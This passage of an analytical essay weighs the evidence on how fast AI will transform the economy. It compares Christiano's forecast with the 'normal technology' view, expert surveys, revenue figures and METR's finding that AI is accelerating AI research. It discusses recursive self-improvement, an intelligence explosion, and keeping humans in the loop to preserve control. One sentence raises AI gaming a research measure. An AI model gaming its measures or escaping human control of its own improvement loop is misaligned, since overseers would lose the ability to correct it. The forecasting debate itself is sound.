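Christiano thought AI's revenue should still count as some evidence. If believers in a fast takeoff think AI's yearly revenue beforehand could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal odds for each tenfold step, then revenue of $1 billion rules out two of the six steps, and the odds shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor is 3. One critic answered that his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about the revenue of today's systems, just as the conservation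 of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it means its supporters can't count the years so far as evidence for it.

The economic evidence seems to support Christiano's view less than the technical evidence does. One sceptic admitted to being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but was still willing to bet at 2:1 against the four-year doubling because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. Another commenter argued that if takeoff had already begun, it was the kind Christiano would call fast, because AI had so far changed the world so little.

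## The case for decades and the evidence by the end of 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, agree with Christiano that AI will transform the world, but expect it to take much longer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that its transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". AI has changed the world little so far, which is consistent with this prediction. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

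### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, such as large language models, developing products that use them, and getting people to adopt those products. Each step can go only so fast, and the economic effect comes only after the last. For example, factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

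Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, five to turn into products and twenty to spread through the economy. If AI made invention instantaneous, the process would still take 25 years. For the transformation to take years rather than decades, as Christiano claims in agreement 8, AI has to shorten the other two stages as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades probably conflicts with Christiano's forecast of years, because slow adoption should still hold AI back after it has added its first 10% to GDP. But the two forecasts may start from different points, and both would be right if AI took fifteen years to add that 10% and then transformed the world in six.

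In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan added a condition to the forecast. He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition matters a lot because Christiano thinks this kind of discontinuity could come within a year.

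### Why automating tasks may not be enough

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied that automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise, so they would continue to limit the pace of progress.

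He pointed to software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, and they ship software only moderately faster.

Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of releasing software. If AI triples coding speed and the rest of the work takes as long as before, releases rise by about 36%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 67%.

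Narayanan also worries that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if researchers all use similar models and their ideas converge.

Patel had replied to the argument from slow adoption in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that AI labour should spread through firms much more easily than human labour does. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm can start another copy of a model it has already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thought firms would spend trillions on AI if it could do their work. He put the labs' revenue at four orders of magnitude below that, and concluded that the models weren't good enough yet.

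If he is right, slow adoption today is weak evidence of how fast firms would adopt a much better system. But his comparison with hiring applies better to office work than to anything that needs a new factory or a regulator's approval.

In November 2026, Patel conceded in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI was still worse than humans "at almost everything". But he thinks that AI research is unusually easy to automate because, as in mathematics, one can check many of the results, and that progress there would carry over to other work, much as the Transformer, designed for translation, proved good at many other things. He expects AI that is good at machine-learning research to fit about six years of progress, from GPT-3 to GPT-6, into one year.

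One critic objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that an AI can't game. Patel replied that researchers already have good ones, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. This is a reasonable answer for AI research, but it doesn't show that a company, hospital or ministry could reorganise itself at the same speed.

### Whether self-improvement runs away

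The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback from AI research will be strong enough for an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself, and stronger still to accelerate. In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain produces a further gain that is a fixed fraction of its size. If that fraction is a fifth, the loop adds 25% to the original gain before fading out, and if it is a tenth, the loop adds 11%.

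Naam also argued that progress gets harder over time, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for caution about predicting runaway growth. Growth heads towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. That couldn't happen if every generation took at least a month. But a system that doubled in efficiency every month would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year, so takeoff could be very short even without a true runaway.

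Agreement 8 doesn't require a runaway. Naam himself expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published his essay, is agnostic about the explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way. Naam's argument therefore weakens the "real chance" of months more than the forecast of years. It would also weaken the forecast of years if investors stopped paying for the exponentially growing resources.

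### What experts expect after human-level AI

Christiano cited no survey when he wrote that most thinkers overestimate how long AI will take to go from large impact to a transformed world. A few surveys of AI researchers include questions about something close to this.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported 170 responses from about 550 people they had invited in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

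In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, though not all answered every question. They used a more demanding starting point, which was unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked separately about AI becoming vastly better than humans and about explosive technological progress.

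| Respondents | What follows human-level AI | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years | Even odds after roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all | Superintelligence | 10% | 75% | 12 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 29 most-cited authors | Superintelligence | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues | AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Grace and colleagues | Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% | 8 years |

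The last column is an interpolation, not a survey result. It treats each pair of medians as one person's view and assumes a lognormal curve, so it is only a rough guide.

The surveys lend some support to Christiano's charge. These researchers were counting from human-level AI, well after his "large impact", and most still gave low odds to a dramatic change within two years. Respondents to the earlier 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also thought explosive progress so soon after human-level AI was possible but improbable. Christiano expected far more to happen in far less time. The surveys can't show whether the researchers overestimate the time needed or Christiano underestimates it, and AI researchers are only a small part of "the broader intellectual world".

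Economists' forecasts fit the charge less well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects estimates that range from marginal effects, or a few per cent of GDP over a decade, to explosive growth. They vary mainly because AI researchers anticipate AGI and most economists don't. An economist who expects AI to add 3% to GDP in a decade thinks large impact is a long way off, but that forecast doesn't cover how long the change would take after that.

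Surveys of arrival dates have the same limitation. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who answers 2047 might expect AI to add 10% to GDP in 2030 or in 2045, so the answer doesn't show how many years they expect between large impact and transformation.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can also give a misleading transition length. In the same survey, the combined forecast for all occupations becoming automatable reached a 50% chance only in 2116, which would imply a 69-year transition. Much of that gap may come from the wording, because the two questions describe nearly the same achievement and different groups answered them.

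### Has the interval begun?

Christiano's first marker for large impact was AI raising GDP by 10%, which has not happened. Ten per cent of world output is more than $10 trillion a year, and the revenue of the frontier AI companies is still a small fraction of that. AI is worth more to its users than this revenue, but not by enough to close the gap.

His second marker is the automation of a significant fraction of knowledge work. AI has met it in programming, if one counts only writing code, but not across knowledge work as a whole. Patel puts information technology at about 1% of the economy and well-scoped coding at a small part of that. Even in software, companies still need people for the rest of the job.

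The third marker, a general feeling that transformative AI is near, is present inside the AI industry but not outside it. The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many people working on AI and AI safety now expect self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world in quick succession. But a general feeling should reach beyond that community, and most economists still don't expect AGI.

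By either measurable marker, the interval had not begun by December 2026, so the lack of a transformed world four years after Christiano's list is not evidence against agreement 8. Rapid progress inside laboratories doesn't yet confirm it either.

### Progress inside the laboratories

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted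 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The doubling has another plausible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks much the same, so it may be the same improvement arriving later.

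Tom Davidson finds METR's interpretation more convincing. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that it strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research but only moderately supports an explosion afterwards. Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which he thinks refutes the strongest bottleneck views. A shortage could still slow the company down later. Cotra is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

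In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives only months after AI surpasses the best human AI researchers. The project's leaders still expect a singularity fairly soon. Mowshowitz writes that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Naam thinks forecasts like these rely too much on benchmarks. Forecasters often extrapolate from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares one such extrapolation with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

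He also found that the gap widened between June and October. Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, as some of his critics objected, and it hasn't published comparable data. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat a day-long benchmark task as equivalent to a day of ordinary work.

The evidence from revenue is also mixed. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of frontier companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. By November growth was slowing, and Patel asked Christiano how that fitted with METR's finding. Eightfold growth couldn't have lasted long, since three more years of it would multiply revenue by 512. Still, if AI's usefulness had started growing twice as fast, as its capabilities had, revenue growth probably wouldn't have slowed so soon.

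### How labs can speed up while the economy doesn't

Williams treats imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and transformation as separate claims, so the first could be true without the third. An AI company can run an experiment, measure the result and build it into the next model without asking customers to change how they work. Most of the economy can't do this, and AI is still too small a sector to move GDP much by itself.

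Narayanan attributes the gap to the usual delay between a technology and its effects, and expects human work and institutions to keep it open. Patel attributes it to abilities AI still lacks, which automated research could supply within a few years. They largely agree about what AI can do for the economy today, so current output figures can't show which view is right.

The more important question is whether much better AI could speed up application and adoption as well as invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Such AI might design products, plan factories and run the robots that build them, in which case adoption would no longer depend on how quickly people reorganise their work. But if people kept control of those steps, superintelligence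 could exist for years before the economy grew fast enough to double in two years.

Some sceptics also see a substantial chance of a short transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

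Narayanan would prefer to keep the human bottleneck even if AI could remove it. He thinks the bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that regulators should focus on preventing AI research from becoming a fully closed loop. If they succeeded, the transition might take decades because people chose to slow it down, even if the technology would have allowed it in years.
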